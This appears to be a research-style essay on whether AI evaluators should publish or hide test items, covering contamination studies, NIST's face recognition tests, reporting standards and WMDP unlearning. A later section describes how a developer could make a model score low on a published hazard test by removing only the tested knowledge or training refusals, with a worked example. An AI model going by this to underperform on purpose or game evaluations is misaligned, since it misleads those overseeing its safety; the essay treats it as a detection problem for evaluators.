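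Preventing gaming and keeping dangerous instructions from attackers require different kinds of secrecy. To prevent gaming, an evaluator has to hide the test items from the developer but can publish them once they are out of use. An evaluator trying to keep dangerous instructions from attackers may never be able to publish the items, but it can show them to a trustworthy developer or an outside reviewer.

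### What a government is looking for

A government may also have reasons to hide what it tests for. A columnist at Semafor makes this case about the unpublished White House framework, under which developers submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. He thinks the framework's real use is to give the government an early look at coming models, which could help with both cyberattack and defence. He also thinks a government would want to keep such things private anyway.

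The topics of the tests could reveal a good deal to a hostile reader, even if the individual questions stayed secret. If an agency tests whether models can break into one particular kind of industrial control system, the reader learns that the agency thinks those systems are vulnerable. If a published list of topics omits some other method of attack, the reader learns that the agency may not be watching for it.

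The argument applies only where the choice of subjects relies on something an adversary doesn't already know. Everyone knows that governments worry about hacking and chemical weapons, so an agency reveals nothing by admitting that it tests for them. The columnist concedes that secrecy does not inspire confidence, and observes that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods. His argument also concerns what the government could gain from seeing a model early, which is different from deciding whether the model is safe to release. An agency that wants advance notice of a new hacking tool has reasons to keep its findings secret even when the public would be safer knowing them.

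## The case for publishing the design and hiding the items

As a compromise, Truong and colleagues propose hiding a test's content and publishing its design, meaning what the test measures and the evidence that it measures this. Their "content" includes the questions and answer keys, as well as the rule for deciding whether a model's output matches the key and the procedure for combining marks on individual questions into one score.

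One precedent for this approach is the SAT, the American college admissions exam. The College Board, which runs it, keeps live questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications, its reasons for testing what it tests, and studies of how well scores predict college grades in different demographic groups. Universities can therefore judge whether the scores are useful without seeing the live questions.

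### Where the scoring rules belong

Under this definition of content, most of the scoring is hidden. But Truong and colleagues, in their argument for openness, include "scoring criteria" and "scoring methods" among the things to publish, and they do not explain how a test maker could do both.

A test maker could publish the general method of marking and hide the marking guide for each question. For example, an agency could announce that experts mark each step of a laboratory procedure right or wrong, without revealing the steps in any answer. This would let a critic object that a ten-step procedure with one fatal error would still earn 90%, without giving the developer any answers.

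Whether to publish the rule that combines the marks is a harder question. Truong and colleagues want it hidden because Chatbot Arena's public rating formula gave companies a target to tune for. In a hazard test, though, the verdict can depend on this rule, so an agency that hides it could reach either verdict from the same answers. Suppose a model scores 90% on questions about obtaining materials and 20% on questions about laboratory work, and the limit for release is 50%. A simple average gives 55%, which is over the limit. If the agency counts laboratory work double, the score falls to 43%, and the model is cleared.

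Truong and colleagues would hide the limit too. They distinguish a limit that an agency has set but not revealed, which a developer can try to guess, from one the agency has not yet set. They cite Bernheim and Whinston (1998), who found that leaving some contract terms open can be an advantage when parts of the work cannot be verified. But outsiders cannot tell a hidden limit from one the agency picked after seeing the score.

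### The parallel with Kerckhoffs's principle

Publishing a test's design while hiding its items resembles a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883. He argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key, which corresponds to the items in a test. Modern cryptographers publish their encryption methods so that others can look for weaknesses, and keep only the keys secret.

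The principle is a good reason to keep the secret part of a test small. Many people have to know a test's design, and an agency that relied on hiding it would have to design a new test after a leak.

Test items are much harder to replace than cryptographic keys. A computer can generate a new key almost instantly, and the new key is as good as the old one. Writing a good test item takes expert work. OpenAI's engineers carried out about ten reviews for every task they kept in SWE-bench Verified, and many of those tasks were still faulty. New items may also be easier or harder than the old ones, which makes it difficult to compare a new model's score with an earlier model's.

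Test items are harder to protect than encryption keys. An evaluator has to show an item to the model to use it, and often has to send it to the developer's server, whereas a key can be used without revealing it to someone who intercepts the encrypted message. A model that has trained on a close copy of a question may also well answer the real one, while a key with even one wrong digit will not decrypt the message.

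### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST has the fullest working example of this approach. Developers send it face recognition software, and NIST runs the software on photographs the developers never see. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, the programme was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test until NIST split it in two and renamed it, keeping the same submission procedures.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) (Ongoing) Still Face 1:1 Verification* (Grother and Ngan, 2017) sets out the plan for one branch, which tests whether software can tell if two photographs show the same person. Developers send NIST a compiled program without the source code. The program turns each photograph into a "template", a numerical summary of the face, then compares templates. NIST publishes the programming interface, operating system, hardware and time limits, which are one second to process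 a standard photograph and five milliseconds to compare two templates. Developers can prepare for these conditions, but they don't see the test photographs in advance.

The rules also stop the software from sending information about the photographs back to its developer. It may not read from or write to any outside file, server or process. It must give the same output for the same input whatever it has processed before, so it cannot learn during the test. If NIST catches software trying to open a connection, it will stop all tests for that organisation and delete all its test reports, according to *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019).

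NIST describes the photographs to developers but provides no training images. It names the categories, such as mugshots and visa photographs, and for some of them points to public collections of similar pictures. It also tells developers that the faces in its images of child exploitation, which are illegal to possess in most jurisdictions, may be tilted, partly covered or very low in resolution. A custodian of questions about biological weapons could similarly explain what makes the questions difficult without distributing them.

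NIST publishes the results and names each program's developer. It reports how often a program wrongly matches two people and how often it fails to match two photographs of the same person, with separate figures for different populations and types of image. Its December 2019 study of demographic differences covered nearly 200 programs.

Published scores also reveal a little about the hidden photographs. A developer that submitted 100 versions of its software and kept the best would gradually fit the software to photographs the developer had never seen. In 2017, NIST allowed two initial entries and then one every three months, and by 2019 the interval was four months. Grother and colleagues say the limit is meant to slow this kind of tuning and save computing resources.

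Truong and colleagues call NIST's system the gold standard in face recognition testing, but they rate its design as only moderately public because outsiders have a limited view of the specific tasks. They attribute much of its credibility to NIST being a government body with no commercial stake in the results. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the system still attracts newcomers, including Iris ID and a Vietnamese company.

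### Why face recognition companies hand over their software

Face recognition companies give NIST a complete trained model, which leading AI developers are unwilling to do. The difference comes largely from how the two industries sell their products. Grother and colleagues explain that customers almost always receive face recognition software as a finished product and use it "as is". A company that already ships copies to customers gives up little by sending one to NIST. Participation is free, and a good public result is useful advertising to the government agencies that rely on these tests.

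Leading AI developers mostly sell access through an API, so giving NIST a copy of the weights would create a new risk of theft. Such a theft would also matter more than the theft of a face recognition program, which can only match faces.

An agency that has the weights still needs somewhere to run the model. The face recognition software runs on ordinary servers, but large language models need much more specialised hardware. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reports that NIST has looked for companies to host models with published weights so that CAISI can evaluate them.

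NIST is now extending the approach to other kinds of AI. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) invites some participants to contribute hidden datasets and others to submit models. For each dataset, it gives the test plan, the kinds of input and output, the number of trials and the scoring formula. One test, on human genetic variants, has 10,000 trials and is scored by average error rate. NIST's *FAQs* promise to protect submitted models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that is not classified. The programme began with results from a single model, and the only model NIST lists is an open-source example, so it is not yet clear whether leading developers will hand over their weights on these terms.

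### What a report can reveal

The STREAM standard sets out what developers could disclose about chemical and biological tests without publishing the items. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers the reports that developers publish about their models. Its main requirements are:

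- The ability the test measures and the threat it relates to, including who the attacker would be and what kind of AI help would matter.
- The number of items, the answer format, who wrote the answer key and whether anyone checked it.
- For written answers, who or what marked them and how well the markers agreed.
- Which version of the model the evaluators tested, with which safeguards, and how they tried to draw out its full ability.
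- Scores with a measure of uncertainty, and the scores of human experts or another comparison.
- What result would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the developer decided this before the test.
- At least one example item with an answer, and whether it is typical of the test.

A developer can publish an example question with the dangerous parts blacked out. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented question about modifying a pathogen. They remove the pathogen's name, replace the laboratory steps in the answer with a note of their number and length, and state that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers can still see that the test demands a long, technical plan rather than a multiple-choice answer, but the example gives an attacker very little information.

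STREAM also conflicts with Truong and colleagues' advice on thresholds, because it gives a developer full credit only for publishing its thresholds. In another invented example, undergraduates average 60%. A model that scores below 60% probably lacks expert troubleshooting skill, while one that scores higher needs further testing. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

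In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports included an example question or specified exactly what evidence would have changed its conclusions. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, but they sent their judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them. The reports date from spring 2025, and the researchers' impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time.

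Some of the omissions made the scores hard to interpret. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions as a test of biological weapons knowledge, so readers could not tell whether it required recalling facts or planning a project. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing one question would have helped a great deal, with much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole set.

The answer format can matter just as much. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's developers recommend a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed the format but did not explain that the easier version might hide an improvement, which it could have done without revealing any questions.

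Government guidance on this is at an early stage. In January 2026, NIST announced draft voluntary guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One of the guidance's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. According to the announcement, consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge.

### Training to the published design

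Advocates of secrecy can object that a detailed design lets a developer write close copies of the items. Suppose an agency announces a safeguard test with 200 prompts about 40 laboratory techniques, lists the techniques and publishes an example prompt. A developer could pay biologists to write 5,000 similar prompts and train its model to refuse them. The model would then do well on the hidden prompts and on any new ones the agency wrote to the same design, so replacing the prompts would not reveal that the model had been trained for the test.

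The training does not make the test less valid if the 40 techniques cover what an attacker needs and the prompts resemble real requests, because the model has learned to refuse what it should. Otherwise, the model may still help with a technique outside the 40, or with one of the 40 when the request is worded differently.

NIST has less reason to worry about this in face recognition. A company that trains its software on more mugshots makes it better at recognising mugshots, which is what customers want. Nobody has a similarly representative collection of the requests that people planning attacks would make.

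An agency can reduce the problem by publishing a longer list of techniques than it tests, and it could do the same with areas of concern. It could also vary the form of the prompts and occasionally check the results against a test with a different design.

### Checking that the items fit the design

Advocates of full publication object that a public design does not let outsiders check whether the hidden items match it. An agency might say that it tests practical troubleshooting when most of its questions test textbook knowledge. The example it prints could be the best of 200. STREAM requires a statement about whether the example is typical, but readers have to take that statement on trust. McCaslin and colleagues, who wrote STREAM, accept that a report can meet the standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed.

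Published figures can reveal some mismatches. If virologists score 62% and undergraduates score 60%, the test probably doesn't measure expertise in virology. If qualified markers often disagree, the marking guide may be unclear. But figures like these could easily have left the faults in SWE-bench Verified undetected. OpenAI could truthfully have reported that engineers had reviewed every task, and nobody outside would have known about the `get_annotation` problem. Scale AI's private leaderboards have the same weakness, because the company explains its methods but outside researchers cannot examine the items.

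An independent reviewer with access to the items could find such faults, but the public would have to trust the reviewer. Cryptographic checks can show that nobody has changed the items since a certain date, but not that they are good.

The SAT and the face recognition tests can also be checked against outside results. Universities see how the students they admit perform, and companies that buy face recognition software see whether it works on their own photographs. If a hazard test wrongly clears a model, though, the first outside evidence of the mistake could be an attack. Evaluators could get safer evidence by measuring how much the model helps people with harmless laboratory work, then publishing how well the hidden test predicted the result.

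## How much scores rise when test items become public

The case for hiding test items depends on how much publishing them distorts scores. Researchers have estimated score inflation by writing new versions of public tests, comparing scores on items published before and after a model's training cutoff, deliberately training models on test items, and auditing tests already in use. Their estimates range from almost nothing to more than 50%, depending on the test, the model and how thoroughly the model was exposed to the items.

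### Calculating the gap

The simplest estimate is the difference between a model's scores on public and held-out items. If a model answers a share p₁ of n₁ public items correctly and a share p₂ of n₂ held-out items, the gap is p₁ − p₂. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Suppose a model scores 72% on 500 public items and 64% on 500 held-out ones. The gap is 8 points, and the standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28/500 + 0.64 × 0.36/500) = 0.029, or 2.9 points. Allowing two standard errors either way, the true gap is probably between 2 and 14 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the evaluator can't tell whether the distortion is minor or serious.

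Smaller test sets measure the gap much less precisely. With 100 items in each set, the standard error would be 6.6 points, so an 8-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 33 items in each, the size of Anthropic's private set on biological weapons, the standard error would be about 11 points.

The formula also assumes that each item is a separate piece of evidence. *KEX-bench*, the subject of *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), tests whether models can attack the core of an operating system. In each test setting, 16 combinations of agent, model and task involved flaws published after the model's training cutoff (the date when its training data ends), but they covered only three different flaws. The researchers declined to calculate a before-and-after success rate because it would have counted the same three flaws repeatedly.

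### New versions of public tests

In 2024, Scale AI commissioned GSM1k as a new version of GSM8k, a public set of school maths problems from 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers tried to make the two tests equivalent. Human writers looked at three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers threw out any problem on which the answers differed. They kept 1,205 of 2,108 problems.

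People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems, compared with 4.07 GSM8k problems, so the new GSM1k test may have been slightly easier.

Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on the public ones in GSM8k. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while leading models such as GPT-4, Gemini and Claude showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8k tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they had memorised some of it, though the relationship was loose (r² = 0.36). The affected models could still do some maths. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower on the new problems but solved more than half of them.

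Leading developers may have been more careful to keep the test out of their training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve the problems whether or not it has seen them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and it would be odd for the company to have protected only its largest model from contamination.

If scores rise because models have memorised test items, the rise can't exceed the share of problems a model could not already solve. A model that can solve 95% of unseen problems can gain at most 5 percentage points from memory, while one that can solve 20% could gain up to 80. Hard hazard tests therefore leave more room for inflation than school maths tests do.

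Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, found larger gaps. They studied part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. They wrote a "retro-holdout", a held-out set created after the original test came out. They required the new set to be similar in meaning to the original and about as difficult for models older than TruthfulQA. They also checked that neither people nor a trained classifier could tell the sets apart. The classifier was right 53.7% of the time, against 50% by chance.

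The 20 models scored up to 16 points higher on the original test than on the new one. The gap was 11.1 points for GPT-4 and 13.1 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 may have gained more here than on school maths because it can work out a sum it has never seen, while a question about a misconception often depends on knowing one fact.

The 16-point gap is probably partly due to luck, since it is the largest of 20. Some of it could also be due to the new questions being harder. The difficulty check had margins of error of 7.4 and 8.0 points for two of the three older models, so the new questions could have been several points harder and still passed.

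### Other causes of a gap

A gap between scores on public and held-out questions measures inflation only if the two sets are otherwise equivalent. If the public questions cover textbook attacks and the held-out ones cover recent malware, a model that has seen neither set may still do worse on the held-out questions.

An evaluator can try to correct for this with a model whose training ended before the public items came out. Suppose this older model scores 40% on the 500 public items in the earlier example and 35% on the held-out items. That suggests the held-out items are about 5 points harder, which leaves 3 points of the 8-point gap that could be inflation. If the errors in the two gaps are independent, the standard error of the 3-point remainder is 4.2 points, so there is no longer much evidence of inflation.

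The correction assumes that new items are harder by the same amount for both models. Haimes and colleagues point out that models old enough to be uncontaminated are almost certainly less capable than current ones. An unfamiliar word might cause the older model to fail an item that the newer one answers correctly.

How test makers choose items can also create a gap between scores on public and new items. TruthfulQA's makers wrote questions, then removed those that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. A new set written without this filter would be easier for similar models. Haimes and colleagues left the filtered questions out of their study because they could no longer access the version of GPT-3 needed to repeat the filtering. Hazard tests that drop every item a current model can solve would have the same problem.

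Wording alone can have a large effect on scores. *CleanScore* (2026) compares scores on original and paraphrased questions. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, uncontaminated models showed a gap of about 0.21. After a correction for this, the gap was 0.187 for models trained on the test and −0.012 for models trained only on HellaSwag's training examples. Models trained on the paraphrased questions had a corrected gap of −0.091, so an auditor who expected contamination to produce a positive gap would have judged them clean.

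### Comparing items by date

If test items have dates, evaluators can check for memorisation without writing a second test. A sharp fall in accuracy on items that came out after a model's training cutoff suggests that the model had memorised earlier ones. But later items may also differ in subject or difficulty. In *PentestEval* (2025), a test of hacking skills, the later group combines flaws published after the cutoff with flaws that were never disclosed or have no entry in the public catalogue. A lower score on that group could reflect the kind of flaw as much as its date.

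How evaluators write the questions can also determine whether they see scores fall. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to write 1,643 multi-step reasoning questions from maths and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models did slightly better on questions from papers published after their cutoffs, by an average of 2.19 points (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78).

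The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of papers in the same collection. This time, the three models did worse on questions from papers published after their cutoffs, by 0.7 to 2.3 points as marked by an AI judge. On a separate collection of maths papers, the drop was 3.5 to 5.3 points. Models had previously shown a clear drop on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but the drop disappeared when an AI model rewrote the problems without changing their solutions.

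A model may have been trained on the relevant papers in both cases, but this may have helped only when the question repeated their wording. So a steady score across the cutoff may show only that training on the material did not help much with these questions, and doesn't rule out that the model was trained on it.

*InteractBench* (2026), which tests competitive programming, sorted its problems by release year and also found no sudden drop in score for any of six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Scores changed gradually as the researchers removed older problems. This is evidence against a large advantage tied to one date, but it does not rule out a small advantage spread over many years.

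### Contaminating models on purpose

Controlled experiments avoid most of these difficulties because the researchers choose each model's training text. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models, with 34 million to 344 million weights, from scratch. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, to the training text.

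With up to ten copies of the problems, the models scored about as badly as those that had never seen them. At around 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies. But when the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, scores fell to almost zero at every level of contamination, because the models had memorised the text rather than learned to solve the problems.

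The researchers also measured how well each model predicted the text of the correct solutions. They fitted the prediction error L to the formula

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

where C is the amount of computing used in training and R is the number of copies. The constants C₀ and α describe how quickly the error falls with more computing. E is the error that would remain however much computing the developer used. It fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316. With just one copy, almost every model already had a lower error than the formula predicts for an uncontaminated model with unlimited computing.

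One copy was enough to leave a clear trace in a model's predictions, but raising the share of correct answers took far more copies. This is a problem for audits that look for memorisation, because a model can show signs of having seen a test without scoring noticeably higher.

Training on more fresh text also reduced the effect, and the larger models tested lost their advantage more readily. Making the models choose words more randomly cut scores by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated models and about two for lightly contaminated ones. An evaluator could easily check for signs of contamination by running a test with more and less randomness and looking for an unusually large drop in scores.

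It is hard to know how these results carry over to leading models. The largest model in the experiment trained on about 7 billion tokens (word fragments), so 100 copies of the test made up about 2% of its training text. The same 100 copies would be a far smaller share of a leading model's training text. Much larger models may also memorise more from each copy and apply what they memorise better to reworded questions.

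Developers can also expose an existing model to a test in later training. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) did this deliberately, and the effect varied too much between tests for a single correction factor to work. Under an intensive version of the training, one model's accuracy rose by 6.5% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and by 32.6% on TruthfulQA. Another model's accuracy rose by 7.1% on MMLU and by 54.3% on RepliQA, a question-answering test.

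### The audits of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found many faulty tasks and also checked for contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the original fix and 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and for the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

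All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash Preview produced details of one task and its repair when GPT-5 gave it only the task's ID.

OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen, but it did not publish an estimate of how much this raised scores. A rough estimate can be based on the 31 tasks, 6.2% of the full 500, that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. In one, the checks required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not in the task description, and the model wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. If exposure explained all 31 successes and no others, it would have raised the score by about 6 points. But the model may have guessed some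 of the hidden requirements, and exposure may also have helped it with ordinary tasks.

Faulty items and contamination make each other worse in programming benchmarks. When a test requires something the task description leaves out, a model that has memorized the original fix can pass while a better programmer fails.

The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that OpenAI's announcement may have had a strategic motive, because a contaminated test can make OpenAI's rivals look better, particularly those with open-source models. But OpenAI also reported contamination in its own model.

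OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro for a time. This test showed fewer signs of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. OpenAI reports that leading models went from passing 23.3% to 80.3% of the test's public tasks in eight months. Some of that rise could be inflation, but models also got better at programming over the same period, and it is impossible to separate the two effects using only scores on public tasks.

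### The audits of EVMbench

EVMbench is closer to a hazard test. It measures whether models can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) says these contracts routinely secure more than $100 billion in cryptocurrency.

OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed EVMbench two weeks after its release. Most of the 120 contract flaws in the test came from public audit contests held in 2024 and 2025. The training cutoffs were May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, so OpenZeppelin concluded that the models had probably seen the audit reports. EVMbench blocks internet access during the test, but this does not prevent exposure during training.

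OpenZeppelin inferred this exposure from the dates. Unlike OpenAI with SWE-bench Verified, it did not question the models about the reports. It also did not measure how much their scores had risen. It has a commercial interest in the subject because it is developing its own AI security tools.

OpenZeppelin then examined some of the newest items, which models were least likely to have memorised, and judged four of them invalid because the attacks they described would not work. This also complicates comparisons by date, because a model that correctly ignored these supposed flaws would lose marks on the newer items, and the lower score could look like evidence that it had memorised the older ones.

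Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested models on 22 real attacks that took place after all the models had been released. All 110 attempts by five agents failed on these incidents, whereas the best agent on EVMbench itself had scored 61.1% for exploiting flaws.

The drop to zero in exploitation does not prove that the EVMbench scores came from memory. The best score for finding flaws rose from 47.5% (57 of 120) to 65% (13 of 20), both from Claude Opus 4.6. The standard error of that 17.5-point difference is 11.6 points, so the rise could be chance, but it gives no sign of a collapse. Peng and colleagues also made the exploitation task harder. An agent had to gather information from a copy of the blockchain, prepare the tokens for the attack and finish with a profit, all without hints. The drop may come entirely from these extra demands or partly from lost memorisation,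 and the experiment can't separate the two.

### When rankings survive

Inflation does less harm to a leaderboard if it raises every model's score by a similar amount. In a 2019 study, Recht and colleagues built new versions of two image-recognition tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their study is the best-known case of models scoring lower on new items while largely keeping their ranking, and Zhang, Da and colleagues modelled their work on it.

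Language models have not always kept their rankings when the test items changed. Some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Peng and colleagues found that one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second of 26 at finding flaws on EVMbench but last of eight on the real incidents, although the latter rank is uncertain because there were so few incidents.

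Even if publication doesn't change how models rank, higher scores can lead to wrong decisions when a decision depends on a fixed limit. Suppose publication adds 5 points to every model's score and the limit on a capability test is 60%. A model with a true score of 57% now gets 62%, and its developer has to delay release unnecessarily. On a safeguard test where a model must score at least 60%, the same 5 points would let a model with a true score of 57% pass when it should fail.

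### Measurements on hazard tests

There are few measurements of score inflation on hazard tests, and most concern computer security. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write an input that triggers a known flaw in real software. It has 1,507 flaws, disclosed between January 2017 and April 2025. The researchers added 139 recent ones partly to check for contamination, and they report no strong effect.

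A small or moderate effect would have been hard to detect. The best agents in the study succeeded about 20% of the time. If a model succeeded 18% of the time on both the 139 recent flaws and the other 1,368, the standard error of the difference between the two rates would be 3.4 points, so inflation of 5 points could go unnoticed.

KEX-bench gives a rough idea of how much knowledge of a published attack can help. Models succeeded in 37 of 495 attempts (7.5%) without a reference attack and in 113 (22.8%) with one. An attack partly remembered from training would probably help less than one in the instructions, but some of the original 37 successes may already have depended on memory.

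Tests of defensive skills give mixed evidence. *CheckerBench* (2026) tests whether models can write programs that detect vulnerabilities. When the researchers disguised the names in 100 tasks, the share in which Claude Opus 4.8 recognised the exact vulnerability fell from 10% to 1%, but its success rate fell by only 3 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate fell by 2 points. Recognising a vulnerability seems to have helped very little, although a difference of two or three tasks could be chance.

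*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) examined BOTS v1, an old public test in which models investigate security incidents using recorded data. When the researchers withheld the data and all the tools, GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%, so about half of the score did not require an investigation. The models may have remembered the answers or inferred some of them from the questions.

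Security tests are especially prone to contamination because their makers often draw on the same public reports of software flaws that developers use as training data. *MiST* (2026), which describes a model trained for cybersecurity, reports removing about 3.78% of candidate training samples to avoid overlap with the tests. Filters like this miss some copies, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that a finding of "no contamination detected" depends on the method and access used and doesn't prove that the training data is clean.

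Comparisons with a held-out set can miss some contamination. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe five kinds and argue that a private test set prevents only the most direct one. If a developer has trained on close copies of both public and private items, both scores will be inflated and the gap between them may be small. A developer that wants a low score on a hazard test could even make its model score lower on the public items than on the private ones.

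Comparable figures are hard to find for chemical, biological and safeguard tests. A custodian could produce them by writing one large pool of items, dividing it at random and publishing half. The two halves would then differ in difficulty and subject only by chance, and the custodian could report the gap between each model's scores on them, with its standard error, without revealing a private item.

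## When developers benefit from low scores on hazard tests

A high score on a hazard capability test can delay a release or bring extra safeguards, so the developer may prefer a low one. On a published maths test, by contrast, a developer that trains on the questions gets a better score and better publicity. Accidental contamination raises scores on both kinds of test, but on a hazard test it hurts the developer by making the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer gaming a hazard test would try to lower the score. It could remove the model's knowledge of the published questions or train it to refuse them, and an evaluator who marks refusals as wrong answers would record a low score either way.

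Safeguard tests keep the usual incentive, and a developer can raise the score by training the model to refuse the published prompts.

| Test type | Cause | Direction of distortion | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Accidental contamination | Score too high | False alarm |
| Capability test | Removal or refusal of the known items | Score too low | False reassurance |
| Safeguard test | Memorised refusals | Score too high | False reassurance |

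Some developers may want a high capability score, such as a company that sells to security firms and wants to show that its model is good at finding software flaws. A developer that fears a false alarm has a good reason to keep hazard tests out of its training data, which helps the evaluator. But software that can find every document resembling a test item would also help a developer that wanted to remove only the tested knowledge.

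### An alarm that only the held-out questions raise

Suppose an agency requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores 60% or more on a test of hazardous biology. It writes 400 questions, publishes 200 chosen at random and keeps the rest secret. A model scores 35% on the published questions and 68% on the held-out ones. If the agency used only the published questions, it would not require stronger safeguards for this model. The published score is 33 points lower than the held-out score, with a standard error of 4.7 points, so the gap is far too large to be chance. If the developer had accidentally trained on the published questions, the model should have done better on those.

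A careful developer would aim for a much smaller drop. Suppose the model starts at 68% on both sets, answering 136 of the 200 published questions correctly. Each question has four options, and the model guesses when it no longer knows the answer. Removing the knowledge behind only 22 of those 136 answers would bring the expected score on the published set just below 60%. The gap would then be about 8 points, with a standard error of 4.8, and an agency looking only at the gap could easily attribute it to chance. But the held-out score would still be 68%, so the agency should base its alarm on that score and treat the gap as a clue.

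### WMDP as a test and a target

The best-known public hazard test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues released it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) because they thought private, narrow hazard tests were holding back research on making models safer. Academics and technical consultants wrote the four-option questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The work cost more than $200,000. The paper describes 4,157 questions, but later researchers generally use a smaller set. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) counts 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

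The questions cover knowledge that leads up to hazardous material, is closely related to it or forms one part of it, but not actual weapons instructions. Experts removed anything they considered sensitive. Li, Pan and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They don't think a high score proves a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a plan. A low score is therefore stronger evidence than a high one, and developers have a reason to manufacture low scores.

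WMDP also had a second purpose from the start, as a target for "unlearning", which means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced a method that adjusts the model to minimise

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget and L_retain both compare the changed model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, with the original model's. To find a direction that represents ignorance, the researchers told the model that it was a novice in a subject, then that it was an expert, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. On hazardous text, L_forget is the squared distance between the changed model's activations and the original activations shifted in that direction. On ordinary text, L_retain is the squared distance from the unshifted original activations, and α controls how much the method favours preserving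 them.

The researchers did not train on the WMDP questions themselves. But their hazardous text for biology consisted of the research papers that the question writers had used. For cybersecurity, they collected material from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and kept the passages most relevant to the test's topics.

The biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its cybersecurity score fell from 42.9% to 24.9%. Guessing would give 25%. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, though the model did much worse on the two subjects closest to biology and cybersecurity hazards, virology and computer security.

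Li, Pan and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. The models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, before and after the removal. This is good evidence that the method did more than erase the public answers. However, the private questions came from the same project and reflected the same view of the threat, so a differently designed test might still have found knowledge the method missed.

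WMDP has since become a standard test for removal methods. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes the ideal result as a score of about 25% with general knowledge intact. Researchers who compare methods this way will tend to choose whatever lowers the WMDP score, even if nobody trains on the test questions. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning tests, had already warned that features common to many of these tests could give a misleading impression of progress.

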